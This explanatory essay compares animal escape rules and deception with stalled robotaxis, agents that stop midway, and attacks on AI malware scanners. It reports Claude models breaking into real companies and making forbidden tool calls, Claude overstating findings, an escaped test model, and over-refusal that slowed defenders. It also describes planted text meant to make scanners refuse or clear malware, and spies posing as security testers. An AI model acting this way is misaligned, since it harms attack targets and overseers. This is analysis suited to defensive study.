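In a response mismatch, an animal recognizes a threat but responds in a way that fails to evade it. The familiar example is a hedgehog that rolls into a ball in front of a car. Lima and colleagues describe experiments in which frogs, toads and salamanders became immobile when faced with car lights, traffic noise or real vehicles. Three species of snake did the same close to a moving vehicle. Turtles withdraw into their shells on busy roads, and deer often freeze. Deer also tend to follow one another across a road. Staying with the group is useful against predators, but the deer that cars hit are often followers.

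Fleeing can also fail if the animal waits too long. Many high-flying birds dodge a hawk only at the last moment, a tactic that leaves too little time to avoid an aircraft. Pilots' reports suggest that about 75% of the birds their aircraft struck had tried to get out of the way, so most had noticed the danger. Lima and colleagues nevertheless suspect that the main problem is habituation, since many birds see dozens of harmless aircraft a day. A late escape could mean that the bird was slow to treat the aircraft as dangerous, or that it followed an escape rule that works only against slower attackers.

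In *Speed kills*, DeVault, Blackwell and colleagues (2015) studied the rule brown-headed cowbirds follow when escaping. They filmed a pickup truck driving straight over a camera on the road and adjusted the playback so that the truck seemed to approach at 60 to 360 km/h. They put wild-caught males, in groups of three, in a chamber with a large screen as one wall and showed each group a single approach. All 140 groups tried to escape, so the problem wasn't a failure to detect the truck.

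The birds fled when the truck seemed to be a certain distance away, whatever its speed. The median distance was 28 metres. In a separate field test, cowbirds needed about 0.8 seconds to travel three metres, roughly the width of a traffic lane. A bird that flees at distance $d$ (in metres) from a vehicle moving at $v$ km/h has

$$t = \frac{3.6\,d}{v}$$

seconds to get clear. The table applies this formula to a bird that always flees at 28 metres.

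| Vehicle speed | Time left at 28 m | Distance needed for 0.8 s |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 1.7 s | 13 m |
| 120 km/h | 0.84 s | 27 m |
| 180 km/h | 0.56 s | 40 m |
| 240 km/h | 0.42 s | 53 m |
| 360 km/h | 0.28 s | 80 m |

The rule stops working at about 126 km/h, which agrees with the experiment, where the cowbirds generally fled too late above 120 km/h. A car on a fast motorway travels at about that speed, and a large jet reaches about 240 km/h at take-off. At 180 km/h and above, the birds' behaviour no longer clearly followed any rule.

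The exact limit is uncertain. The videos were silent, and in earlier outdoor experiments cowbirds fled from a real vehicle at about 36 metres, which would be enough to escape one travelling at up to about 160 km/h. The rule may not be entirely inherited, since DeVault and colleagues suggest that cowbirds might have learned a suitable distance from slower vehicles. They also cite a field study in which European birds fled earlier on roads with higher speed limits but did not respond to the speed of the individual car.

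Other species make similar mistakes. DeVault, Blackwell and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Vehicle Speed on Flight Initiation by Turkey Vultures*, drove a truck at vultures lured to roads with carcasses. The vultures fled from 1.85 times as far away at 90 km/h as at 30 km/h, but the truck was going three times as fast, so they had only 62% as much time to escape. Four approaches at 90 km/h (17%) ended in near collisions, compared with none at 60 km/h and one at 30 km/h. In *Inefficacy of mallard flight responses to approaching vehicles*, by Guenin, Pakula and colleagues (2024), mallards did even worse, letting a real vehicle come closer the faster it went.

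A toad that freezes needs a different response, but a cowbird only needs to flee sooner. Fleeing at a greater distance would save it from fast vehicles but make it flee unnecessarily early from slow ones. Fleeing based on the time left before impact would avoid that trade-off. According to the 2022 study *Can we use antipredator behavior theory to predict wildlife responses*, people who cross a road in a simulator by judging the car's distance are more likely to be hit than those who estimate its arrival time. People can therefore use a better rule, but it is less clear whether a cowbird could.

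### Robotaxis in a power cut

Driverless cars also have a protective response, which is to slow down, stop or request help from a person when a situation is unclear. This response caused serious problems in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm.

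Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that it designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for an answer. These requests caused no notable trouble in the first hours of the outage. At about 5 pm the number of requests began to rise far above normal, and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

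A small remote staff can support a large fleet if cars run into problems at different times, but a power cut causes the same problem for hundreds of cars at once. If, for example, the cars send 12 requests a minute and the staff can answer 10, then after an hour 120 requests are waiting and a new one takes 12 minutes to reach the front of the queue. The real figures are not public, because Waymo declined to tell a city hearing how many remote workers it has for each car.

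The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School pointed out that some of the waiting robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car as independent.

Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, or about two per car. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, evidently most of them without a long wait. The figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis reported by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, is probably the number of stops rather than cars.

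In more than 96% of the long stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, but people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. According to the SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

The waiting was a response mismatch. A dark intersection is dangerous, and a car that waits for advice is unlikely to hit anyone, so waiting is a sensible precaution when one light fails and an answer comes quickly. But a waiting car blocks traffic if hundreds of lights fail and answers are slow.

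Some of the requests were probably false alarms too. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes them as a precaution from the company's early deployment, and the cars already had a workable rule for dark traffic lights. Waymo's changes mainly aim to reduce these unnecessary requests. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, and cars there make fewer requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark lights also alerts staff. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), Waymo's Chinmay Jain says that cars in a region-wide outage no longer need to contact remote staff at dark lights.

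These changes should prevent a repeat of the same event. They help less if cars request help for a reason nobody anticipated, because a car that gets no answer still needs a safe fallback. Parking would often be better than waiting in a traffic lane, and Waymo did eventually direct its cars to pull over during the outage. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake.

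Waymo cars caused another jam on 4 July 2026. ABC7 News' *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of the cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and that some ran out of power and had to be towed. This is weaker evidence of a faulty default, because human drivers get stuck in heavy traffic too.

### Cars that did not hold back

In November 2026, Waymo cars made the opposite mistake. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reports that three of them entered an active construction closure on Route 101, south of San Francisco. Another appeared to try to get past a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers hold back the cars behind them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. It cited repeated entries into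 construction zones with workers present, and said similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective action.

Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Chen (2026) reports in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* that a recall followed.

These incidents are under-triggering, because there was danger and the cars did not respond protectively. It is harder to tell whether the cue was missing, because the software did not recognise the cones or signs as a closure, or discounted, because the software recognised them but treated the lane as probably still open. The DMV's stated reasons concern where the cars drove and don't settle this. The traffic break is even more ambiguous. Driving round a slow vehicle is often correct, so a car that mistook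 the patrol vehicle for ordinary slow traffic would have chosen a reasonable response to the wrong situation.

Making the cars more cautious in general might have kept them out of the construction zone, but it would have produced even more requests for help during the power cut. The changes Waymo made after December probably did not cause the November incidents, because they concern dark traffic lights and freeways have no traffic lights.

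Neither episode shows that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers overall. Maxwell (2026) reports in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* that Waymo's own data show its cars are significantly less likely than human drivers to cause serious injury crashes. But crash rates don't capture every harm, such as a patient dying when an ambulance arrives 40 minutes late. Maxwell also summarises a CNN investigation that concluded robotaxis may reduce many of the risks of human driving while creating new ones, such as disruption to emergency services.

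### When an agent stops halfway

When a language model refuses to answer a question, the user goes without help, but nothing else changes. An agent that stops halfway through a task may leave things worse than before. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's orders to a new database. It copies the old records, switches the website over page by page, and then deletes the old database. If it stops after copying, the shop just has a spare copy, but if it stops during the switch, orders will be split between the two databases, and more will be misplaced until somebody notices.

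Let $S_k$ be the harm from abandoning the task after step $k$, $F_k$ the harm from continuing if the agent's suspicion is correct, and $p$ the probability that it is correct. If continuing does no harm when the suspicion is wrong, and the agent can only stop or continue, stopping is better when

$$p > \frac{S_k}{F_k}$$

Suppose continuing with a dangerous request would do 1,000 units of harm. If refusing at the outset does one unit of harm, a 0.1% chance that the request is dangerous is enough to justify refusing. If stopping during the switch does 200 units, the chance has to exceed 20%. An agent that learned its threshold from refusing questions would therefore stop too readily partway through some tasks.

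Two cases from 2026 show that stopping can already be a practical problem for agents. Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outsider's machine after it tried and failed to abandon the exercise, and Claude Fable 5's classifiers could halt an agent at almost any step if its developer had not set up a fallback. Neither case shows harm from the half-finished work itself. The stalled robotaxis are better evidence of that.

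There is a good argument for telling agents to stop anyway. A simple rule is easier for people to predict and check, and an agent that is allowed to continue whenever stopping would do harm can use that exception as an excuse to finish its task. Claude Mythos 5 found reasons to believe that its targets were simulated, and such a model could probably also find reasons to believe that stopping was dangerous. The formula also requires good estimates of $S_k$ and $p$, which an agent may struggle to make in the middle of a task.

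Developers can avoid much of this problem by choosing stopping points before the task begins. Many databases group changes into transactions, which take effect completely or not at all, so an interruption leaves the old records intact. An agent could work in similar units and pause only between them. Sent emails and completed payments are hard to take back, so any check has to come before the action. Cartagena and Teixeira found that in some runs, a model refused in words only after it had attempted a forbidden tool call.

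Asking a person works as a default only if someone answers in time. Thousands of agents that depend on the same online service could all ask for help at once when it fails, as the robotaxis did when the lights went out. So each agent needs an instruction for what to do if no answer comes, such as undoing the current step and waiting at the last safe stopping point.

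## How adversaries exploit caution and its gaps

In most of the cases so far, the safety heuristic failed by accident. Hotels light their grounds for their guests, for example, and hatchlings crawl towards the lamps. An adversary gains from such a failure and may try to cause it.

An adversary can avoid triggering a defense by appearing harmless. The common cuckoo, which leaves other birds to raise its young, lays eggs that resemble those of its host. An adversary can also set off a false alarm and benefit from the response. Female cuckoos seem to do this with a call that sounds like a hawk's.

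### How a rare weakness becomes common

When an environment changes by accident, the harm from a faulty rule depends on how often the fault comes up. If $P(x)$ is the probability of situation $x$ and $L(x)$ is the harm that the rule allows in it, the average harm is

$$\sum_x P(x)\,L(x)$$

If a situation is rare enough, even a serious fault in handling it adds little to this sum, so selection and training can leave the fault uncorrected. But an adversary can create the situation on purpose. The harm then approaches the largest $L(x)$ among the situations the adversary can find and produce, however rare they used to be.

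Suppose a scanner checks a million files a year, 1,000 of them malicious, and misses any malicious file containing an odd phrase found in one file in 100,000. A malicious file would contain the phrase by chance about once a century. If attackers learn of the fault and add the phrase to all their files, all 1,000 get through every year, although the scanner hasn't changed.

An adversary can find such a fault without understanding it. If some female cuckoos happened to sound more like hawks, and hosts raised more of those cuckoos' young as a result, selection would have spread the call. People can search for faults faster than selection does, and they can copy one another. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a comment in FRUITSHELL, a malicious script from 2025. The comment did nothing when the script ran and was there only to persuade any AI model reading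 the file that the script was harmless. Over the next 15 months, the security group Cisco Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine unrelated scripts by at least four attackers.

### Cuckoos that sound like hawks

A female cuckoo lays her egg in secret, but afterwards she often makes a loud chuckling call, which would seem to reveal her. In 2017, York and Davies proposed in *Female cuckoo calls misdirect host defences towards the wrong enemy* that the call helps her because small birds mistake it for the call of a sparrowhawk, which eats them.

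Researchers played the calls of female cuckoos, male cuckoos, sparrowhawks and harmless doves to reed warblers, a common cuckoo host. They also tested tits, which cuckoos rarely target, so tits have little reason to care about a cuckoo. AFP's *Scientists expose true extent of cuckoo's cunning* (2017) reports that the female cuckoo's call made tits as vigilant as a hawk's call did.

The last experiment tested whether the call protects the egg. According to *Female cuckoos might have the last laugh*, an account of the same study, the researchers painted one egg in a warbler's nest to imitate a cuckoo's, put a model cuckoo above the nest and played one of the four calls. Warblers rejected the painted egg less often after a female cuckoo or hawk call than after a male cuckoo or dove call. The calls did not affect how much the warblers mobbed the model.

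The cuckoo exploits the warbler's caution about hawks to get past its caution about strange eggs, because attending to one danger leaves the bird less attention for the other. The University of Cambridge (2017) suggests that this tactic keeps working because hawks and female cuckoos both call infrequently, and because a warbler that ignores a real hawk may die, while one that mistakes a cuckoo for a hawk may rear a cuckoo chick.

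*Female Cuckoo Calls Deceive Their Hosts by Evoking Nest-Leaving Behavior*, a 2022 study of Oriental reed warblers, points out that a warbler hearing the call might instead recognise the cuckoo and leave the nest to distract or attack it. The tits' reaction is hard to explain that way, but the explanation could still hold for warblers.

Red-backed shrikes, which cuckoos used to parasitise often, can tell cuckoo calls from hawk calls. Sulej, Charalambidou and Golawski (2025), in *Red-backed Shrikes (Lanius collurio) resist acoustic mimicry by the Common Cuckoo*, played one recording at each of 62 nests in Poland. Shrikes responded to 73% of the cuckoo calls and 52% of the hawk calls, a difference that could be due to chance. However, they approached the loudspeaker more often after cuckoo calls, hid more often after hawk calls, and looked up at the sky only after hawk calls.

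Sulej and colleagues repeated the test in Cyprus on migrating shrikes, which have no nests for cuckoos to lay eggs in. Their statistical model implies that these birds reacted to about 48% of the hawk calls, 20% of the cuckoo calls and 10% of the dove calls. The difference between responses to cuckoo and dove calls was not significant. So hawk and cuckoo calls differ enough for at least one species to use a more precise rule, though shrikes may have acquired it over a long history with cuckoos.

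Even a correct alarm can help an adversary. *Host alarm calls attract the unwanted attention*, a 2019 study, found that host birds' alarm calls, which are meant to drive off enemies, also attract cuckoos, which may use the calls to find nests. Similarly, an attacker who can see which files a scanner blocks learns something about what the scanner detects.

### How much deception an alarm can tolerate

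A false signal works only while listeners respond to it, and too many false signals make responding a bad policy. Let $f$ be the share of alarm signals that are false. Using the costs from the threshold rule, a listener that can't tell true signals from false ones should respond as long as

$$f < \frac{C_{\text{miss}}}{C_{\text{miss}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}$$

If ignoring a real threat and responding to a false one are equally harmful, an animal should stop responding once more than half the signals are false. If ignoring a real hawk is 50 times as harmful as leaving the nest for nothing, a warbler should keep responding until about 98% of hawk-like calls come from cuckoos. The caution that protects an animal from a very dangerous enemy therefore also lets mimics of that enemy exploit it easily, even when most of the signals are false.

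The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, steals food by giving false alarms, and it varies its calls, which may keep its victims from learning to ignore them. Drongos in the Kalahari Desert follow meerkats and pied babblers and warn them when a predator approaches. But when one of these animals finds a large piece of food, a drongo may give a false alarm and take the food while the animal runs for cover. Stolen food makes up about 23% of what drongos eat. Flower and colleagues (2014) recorded 51 types of alarm call from 64 drongos, and many of the calls were copied from other species. A drongo whose false alarm had failed tended to try a different call next.

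To test why switching helps, the researchers played alarm calls to babblers. The babblers responded less when the same call was repeated, but not when the last call was of a new type. They evidently kept something like a separate $f$ for each call, so a drongo with many calls can deceive them more often. Its true warnings also help it, because a babbler that ignored drongos altogether would miss real predators.

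Harmless species that look dangerous face the same limit. The scarlet kingsnake has red, black and yellow rings like those of the venomous coral snake. In 2001 Pfennig, Harcombe and Pfennig reported an experiment in which they set out ringed and plain model snakes in places with and without coral snakes. Predators avoided the ringed models only where coral snakes lived. Without coral snakes, $f$ is 1, so a predator that avoids ringed snakes loses meals and gains no protection.

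### Deception as a tool

People also deceive animals on purpose, often to protect other species. *Trojan Females and Judas Goats* (Robertson, Ostfeld and Keesing, 2017) distinguishes evolutionary traps, which arise by accident, from deception, in which a sender gains by misinforming a receiver. A trap that people set deliberately can count as deception, though the animal makes the same kind of error in both cases.

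The most successful example from pest control is the removal of more than 230,000 feral goats from three of the Galápagos Islands. Hunters on the ground and then in the air killed about 99% of them. The rest were the hardest to find, so managers put radio collars on captured females and released them. These "Judas goats" joined other goats, and hunters followed the signal and shot their companions. Managers later sterilised the collared females and gave them hormones that kept them in heat, which attracted wary males. Goats are usually safe in the company of other goats, but a collared companion led hunters to them.

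Other traps exploit the search for food or a place to breed. For example, farmers can surround maize with plants whose scent attracts stem-boring moths but whose tissues don't support the larvae. Robertson and colleagues warn that pests may learn or rapidly evolve to avoid a trap. If some animals ignore the lure and live to breed, their young may ignore it too, so a trap that kills quickly and completely is more likely to keep working.

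Norbury and colleagues (2021) used the limit on deception to protect shorebirds' nests in New Zealand, where introduced mammals such as ferrets and cats find them by smell. The researchers spread bird scents at nesting sites for five weeks before the birds arrived and eight weeks afterwards. Predators that followed the scent found no food and apparently stopped following it. The odds that a nest would hatch doubled or tripled, and sites with the scent produced 1.7 times as many chicks over 25 to 35 days.

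A drongo needs its false alarms to be rare enough that listeners keep responding. Norbury and colleagues, by contrast, made false food scents so common that predators stopped responding to them. An adversary could make an alarm useless in the same way, by setting it off until nobody pays attention.

### Malware that provokes a refusal

Many companies use language models to check software for malicious code. The model receives an instruction to look for malware, followed by the contents of a file. Language models can't reliably separate their instructions from the material they examine, so an attacker who writes the file can influence the model.

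In June 2026 two security firms described attackers who tried to provoke refusals from AI models. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* covers a campaign that stole passwords and access keys from programmers' computers through malicious packages on the Python repository PyPI. The newest wave added 23 package versions, including compromised versions of real bioinformatics tools. The attackers included text that played no part in running the program but was meant to make an AI model refuse to analyse the file. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* describes this text as a request for help with biological and nuclear weapons.

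Socket concluded that the text could derail poorly designed scanners but reported no test. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes a test by Cohen's company, JFrog, which found similar text in a sample from the related Shai-Hulud campaign and gave the file to several AI systems. Claude refused in every setting, including the chatbot, the programming interface and Anthropic's coding agent. Google's Gemini blocked the file through its programming interface but identified the malware in its chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run copy of Qwen all read the file and flagged both the malware and the planted text.

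In the blocked cases, Cohen saw the models begin to describe the suspicious code before a separate safety layer deleted the answer. The models had correctly detected the malware, but the safety layer responded to a different danger that wasn't there. Similarly, the warbler with a painted egg responds to an imaginary hawk instead of a real threat.

Cohen doesn't say how many times the test was run, and the results apply only to particular settings in June. *Tom's Hardware* adds only one case, which it calls unscientific, in which a user asked Claude Fable 5 to scan such a file and the chat was paused. By contrast, *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) found that inert text, including text about weapons, had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6 in seven tests. The blocks may therefore have come from a classifier outside the model, or have depended on the exact text.

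State-backed attackers have used the idea too. *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026) reported on 31 August that the security company ESET had found a fake request about nuclear weapons in a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 had used against a target in Ukraine. The script was designed to install a program that fetches further malware. The group's intent is clear from the script, but ESET reported no test of whether the text stopped any scanner.

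JFrog's results are enough to call the blocks misfires. Other systems analysed the same file without giving anyone help with weapons, so a better rule was available. However, none of these reports documents a break-in that succeeded because an AI model refused to analyse a file.

### Claims of harmlessness

The more familiar trick, which the FRUITSHELL comment attempted, is to get a scanner to classify a malicious file as safe. Talos studied 84 samples from four families of malware that contained text aimed at AI models. The most effective techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. Fetterman notes that such text has to be readable to work, so defenders can always search for it.

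Cloudflare (2026), an internet infrastructure company, measured the effect of false safety notices more systematically. In March 2026 it found a script on its network with thousands of lines assuring AI reviewers that the code was legitimate. It then inserted different numbers of such notices into 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive and asked seven unnamed models to judge them. The full experiment involved 18,400 requests. The table shows the share of scripts that each model called malicious.

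| Model | No notices | 20 notices | 1,000 notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% |
| Frontier 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Frontier 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% |
| Non-frontier 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% |
| Non-frontier 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| Non-frontier 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| Non-frontier 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% |

Twenty reassuring notices fooled one model badly and another slightly, made no difference to a third, and led the other four to detect more malware. With 1,000 notices, five of the seven models did better than with none. The average detection rate barely changed at 20 notices (from 68% to 67%) and rose to about 75% at 1,000. Most models seem to have treated a large number of notices as a sign of fraud, so this deception also loses its effect when an attacker overdoes it.

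Every script in the test was malicious, so higher detection does not necessarily mean better judgement. A model that became more suspicious of everything would show the same improvement. Non-frontier model 3 may have done this, since it flagged 82% of the scripts instead of 68% when the 1,000 notices were in Russian, although the code was identical. If the language of a comment makes a model suspicious, honest Russian programmers may get more false alarms. A test with harmless scripts would have measured this.

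Cloudflare also reports that notices lowered detection most when they made up less than 1% of a file. Detection of those files averaged 53%, compared with 67% for scripts without notices. But the same number of notices makes up a smaller share of a larger file, and the models were already worse at detecting large files. Without notices, they detected about 94% of scripts under 100 kilobytes and 18% of those over three megabytes. Adding 20 notices to the largest scripts lowered detection by only about five percentage points. File size therefore probably explains much of the difference that Cloudflare attributes to subtle wording.

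With 1,000 or more notices, two of the frontier models sometimes returned garbled text or a refusal instead of a verdict. An attempt to prevent an alarm can therefore produce no verdict, as the weapons text does.

### Spies who posed as testers

An attacker can also mislead a model about who is asking. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The company had detected the campaign in mid-September. A small number of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

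The operators of the espionage campaign told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing its clients' defences. Such firms break into systems with the owner's permission, so the claim made danger seem less likely without hiding what Claude was doing. This is a case of a discounted cue in which an adversary supplied the reason to discount it. In the exercises where Claude models later broke into real companies, the models concluded for themselves that their targets were simulated or permitted.

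The deception worked for a time, but Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented login details that did not work, which slowed the operators down. Monitoring across many requests also gave Anthropic evidence that no single request contained. A tester and a spy can send identical requests, so a model needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as who the customer is and whether the network's owner has agreed to the test. A determined group might forge that evidence too.

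### What a refusal should count as

When a scanner refuses to examine a file, the software around it still has to handle the file. If that software checks only for warnings, it will treat the refusal as a clean result.

Suppose a model misses 5% of the malicious files it analyses, and attackers plant text that makes it refuse to analyse 60% of their files. A stricter version refuses 90%. The table shows how many malicious files get through under three policies if a second scanner misses 20% of the malicious files it receives and human reviewers make no mistakes.

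| Treatment of refused files | 60% refused | 90% refused |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as clean | 62% | 90.5% |
| Sent to a second scanner | 14% | 18.5% |
| Held until a person has checked them | 2% | 0.5% |

If refused files are treated as clean, a more cautious model helps the attacker. Sending those files to a second scanner removes most of the problem, but in this example the second scanner misses more than the first, so provoking a refusal still helps the attacker. The stricter model lets fewer malicious files through only when refused files stay blocked. Cohen and ESET both advise further checks when a model gives no answer, and Cohen suggests ordinary static analysis, a sandbox (an isolated computer on which to run the file) or human review.

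If every refused file is held, an attacker could overwhelm the people who check them by submitting large numbers of harmless files that provoke refusals, much as the power cut overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff. Cohen sensibly recommends treating planted text as evidence against a file, but a rule that automatically blocked files containing such text would let an attacker get an honest project blocked by adding the text to it.

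Refusals can hinder defenders even when no attacker provokes the refusals. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated a break-in by an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from a test in July 2026. The cloud-based model that Hugging Face normally used refused to help with the forensic work, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, but lost time. Organisations with less expertise might not have managed the switch during an attack.

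Bianco, who works at Talos, argues that attackers can choose models that don't refuse them, so strict safeguards mainly slow down defenders. But the spies who used Claude chose to deceive a restricted model, which suggests that, at least in 2025, the alternatives were not good enough for them. In a second article, *Sorry, I can’t help with that*, Bianco proposes letting security teams set their own limits and temporarily lift particular safeguards when they have authorisation. This would reduce refusals like the one at Hugging Face, but the spies claimed to be the kind of people who would receive such an exemption.

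Making a model refuse more hacking requests would have hindered the spies but helped the malware authors. Relaxing the same safeguard for anyone who claims to be a defender would do the reverse. A model could avoid part of this trade-off by judging what its answer would enable. Reporting that a file steals passwords doesn't help anyone carry out an attack, whatever else the file contains, but working commands for attacking a bank's network can do harm no matter who asks for them.

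## How misfires are corrected

An animal can correct a faulty rule only if it finds out that the rule is faulty, and after many misfires it doesn't. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* divides learning into four steps, in which an animal perceives a cue, responds, experiences an outcome and adjusts. An animal killed by its first mistake never reaches the last step. Frogs often leave a pond after laying their eggs, so they don't see the tadpoles die if the pond dries out. An animal that runs from something harmless comes away unhurt, just as it would if it had escaped from a real predator.

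Experience can strengthen a mistake. Gannets that learn to follow fishing boats get easy meals of discarded fish, but these fish are poor food for their chicks. Because the parent gets the meal at once and the harm to the chicks comes later, the habit becomes harder to break with experience.

### Why avoidance prevents learning

*Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* (Meacham and Bergstrom, 2015) shows that excessive caution can last even in animals that learn as well as possible. It models a fox that comes across burrows one at a time and decides whether to explore each one. The fox gains one unit if the burrow holds a rabbit and loses one unit, through injury, if it holds a badger. Badgers occupy a quarter of the burrows in a good environment and three-quarters in a bad one, and the fox initially considers the two environments equally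 likely. If it leaves a burrow alone, it gains nothing and learns nothing about which environment it is in.

Each badger triples the odds that the environment is bad, and each rabbit divides them by three. After $b$ badgers and $r$ rabbits, the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{bad})}{P(\text{good})} = 3^{\,b-r}$$

When the odds are 3 to 1 against a good environment, the fox loses an average of a quarter of a unit on its next dig. It should still dig, because if the environment turns out to be good, it can gain from every later burrow. Once it has met two more badgers than rabbits, the odds are 9 to 1 and it should stop digging, which means it learns nothing more about the environment.

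In a good environment, the chance that badgers ever get two ahead is $(\tfrac{1}{4} \div \tfrac{3}{4})^2 = \tfrac{1}{9}$, or 11.1%. This matches the share of foxes that wrongly believed the environment was bad after 20 burrows. In a bad environment, only 0.2% wrongly believed it was good, because an overconfident fox keeps digging and soon meets more badgers. A more optimistic rule would lower the foxes' average gains.

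Meacham and Bergstrom also let the fox listen at each burrow before deciding. Badgers are much louder than rabbits in the good environment but only slightly louder in the bad one, and the fox has to learn which environment it is in. Foxes that stay away now learn a little from the noise, so none stays permanently mistaken. After 20 burrows, 8.8% of foxes in the good environment were still too cautious, while 4.5% of those in the bad environment were too bold.

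In the model, forcing an overcautious animal to face the cue corrects its mistake, which is how exposure therapy treats human phobias. Exposure doesn't always work, because an animal can become more sensitive each time it hears a sound loud enough to set off a fixed startle response. Badgers in the model injure foxes but never kill them, so the model doesn't apply to dangers that kill at the first encounter.

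A language model's refusal hides information in a similar way, because nobody finds out what the user would have done with an answer. But developers, unlike the fox, can write thousands of requests they know to be harmless, count the refusals, and retrain the model without anyone getting hurt.

### Changing the cue or the payoff

Robertson and Blumstein list several remedies for evolutionary traps that change the animal's surroundings rather than the animal. The most direct is to change the cue. Aquatic insects lay eggs on solar panels because the panels polarise reflected light as water does. Adding a grid of white lines that don't polarise light almost entirely stops the attraction, and an anti-reflective coating reduces it to a lesser extent. Male beetles that had been mating with beer bottles went back to females after the manufacturer happened to remove the bumps around the base of the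 bottles.

Managers can also make the mistaken choice less harmful. Young African penguins swim to cold, plankton-rich water that used to hold plenty of sardines and anchovies, but fishing has removed most of them. Experimental fishing closures improved chick survival and raised annual population growth by up to one percentage point. That is a useful gain, although the South African population had been shrinking by 5.6% a year.

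A third option is to keep animals away from the trap, for example by putting nets over commercial fish ponds where grebes settle but can't find fish small enough for their young. A fourth is to make a better habitat more attractive. Street lights on bridges draw aquatic insects away from rivers, and the insects lay their eggs on the asphalt. Lamps at the base of the bridge keep them near the water.

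In the threshold rule, changing the cue restores discriminability because the dangerous option no longer looks like the good one. Improving the outcome makes mistakes less harmful, and keeping animals away makes them less frequent. All three measures can work for an animal that cannot learn, but the old rule remains and will misfire again if the measures stop.

The success of Florida's turtle lighting programme is hard to measure. More than 83 coastal municipalities have adopted the recommended lighting rules, and the main power company has refitted over 1,000 street lights. Robertson and Blumstein credit these and other conservation efforts with a hundredfold increase in green turtle nests. The lighting changes probably account for only part of that increase, since turtles can take decades to mature and the lighting work Robertson and Blumstein describe began in the early 2000s. Lamps were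 still disorienting hatchlings at many nests in Pinellas County between 2018 and 2023.

Developers can also change an AI model's surroundings. They can add a cue by reminding the model of its task's scope just before a harmful step, though the effect on Claude Mythos 5 faded within a few turns. They can also use software to stop forbidden tool calls from going through, but models keep attempting them.

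### Teaching quolls and exposing bilbies

Robertson and Blumstein note that researchers have not documented well how much learning and evolution help animals escape traps. Two Australian trials provide some of the best evidence on teaching animals to avoid a new danger.

Northern quolls eat frogs and small mammals, and they also attack cane toads, which usually kill them. In a 2010 study, O'Donnell, Webb and Shine fed captive-reared young quolls a small dead toad containing a chemical that causes nausea, then released them with untrained quolls in places with toads. The trained quolls survived up to five times as long. Because their first toad sickened them without killing them, they learned to treat the smell and taste of toads as signs of danger.

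Training quolls to avoid toads did not teach them to avoid other dangers. The toad-trained quolls in a later release in Kakadu National Park came from a predator-free island and lacked the cue to avoid dingoes, which killed many of them.

Natural selection can also add a cue that an inherited heuristic lacks. Some quoll populations in Queensland survived the arrival of toads, and Kelly and Phillips found that their captive-born young tend to avoid toads without training. The young of crosses between these quolls and quolls from toad-free areas also tend to avoid toads, which suggests that managers could spread the trait by moving a few animals.

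Feral cats have helped to eliminate the greater bilby, a burrowing marsupial, from most of its range. In a study published in 2019, Ross, Letnic and colleagues kept one bilby population with a small number of cats for about two years, inside a fenced reserve in South Australia, while another lived without cats. They then moved bilbies from both populations to an area with cats. After 40 days, about 70% of the bilbies that had lived with cats were alive, compared with about a third of the others. The bilbies that had lived with cats may have learned to be wary, or their population may have become warier through selection, as cats killed its least wary members.

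An earlier, quicker method failed. Moseby, Cameron and Crisp reported in 2012 that short training sessions with cat scent and a cat carcass changed how bilbies behaved around the scent, but trained bilbies survived no better after release than untrained ones. A stronger response in a test is therefore not enough to show that training protects an animal in the wild, and the same caution applies to tests of AI models.

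### Training on reasons

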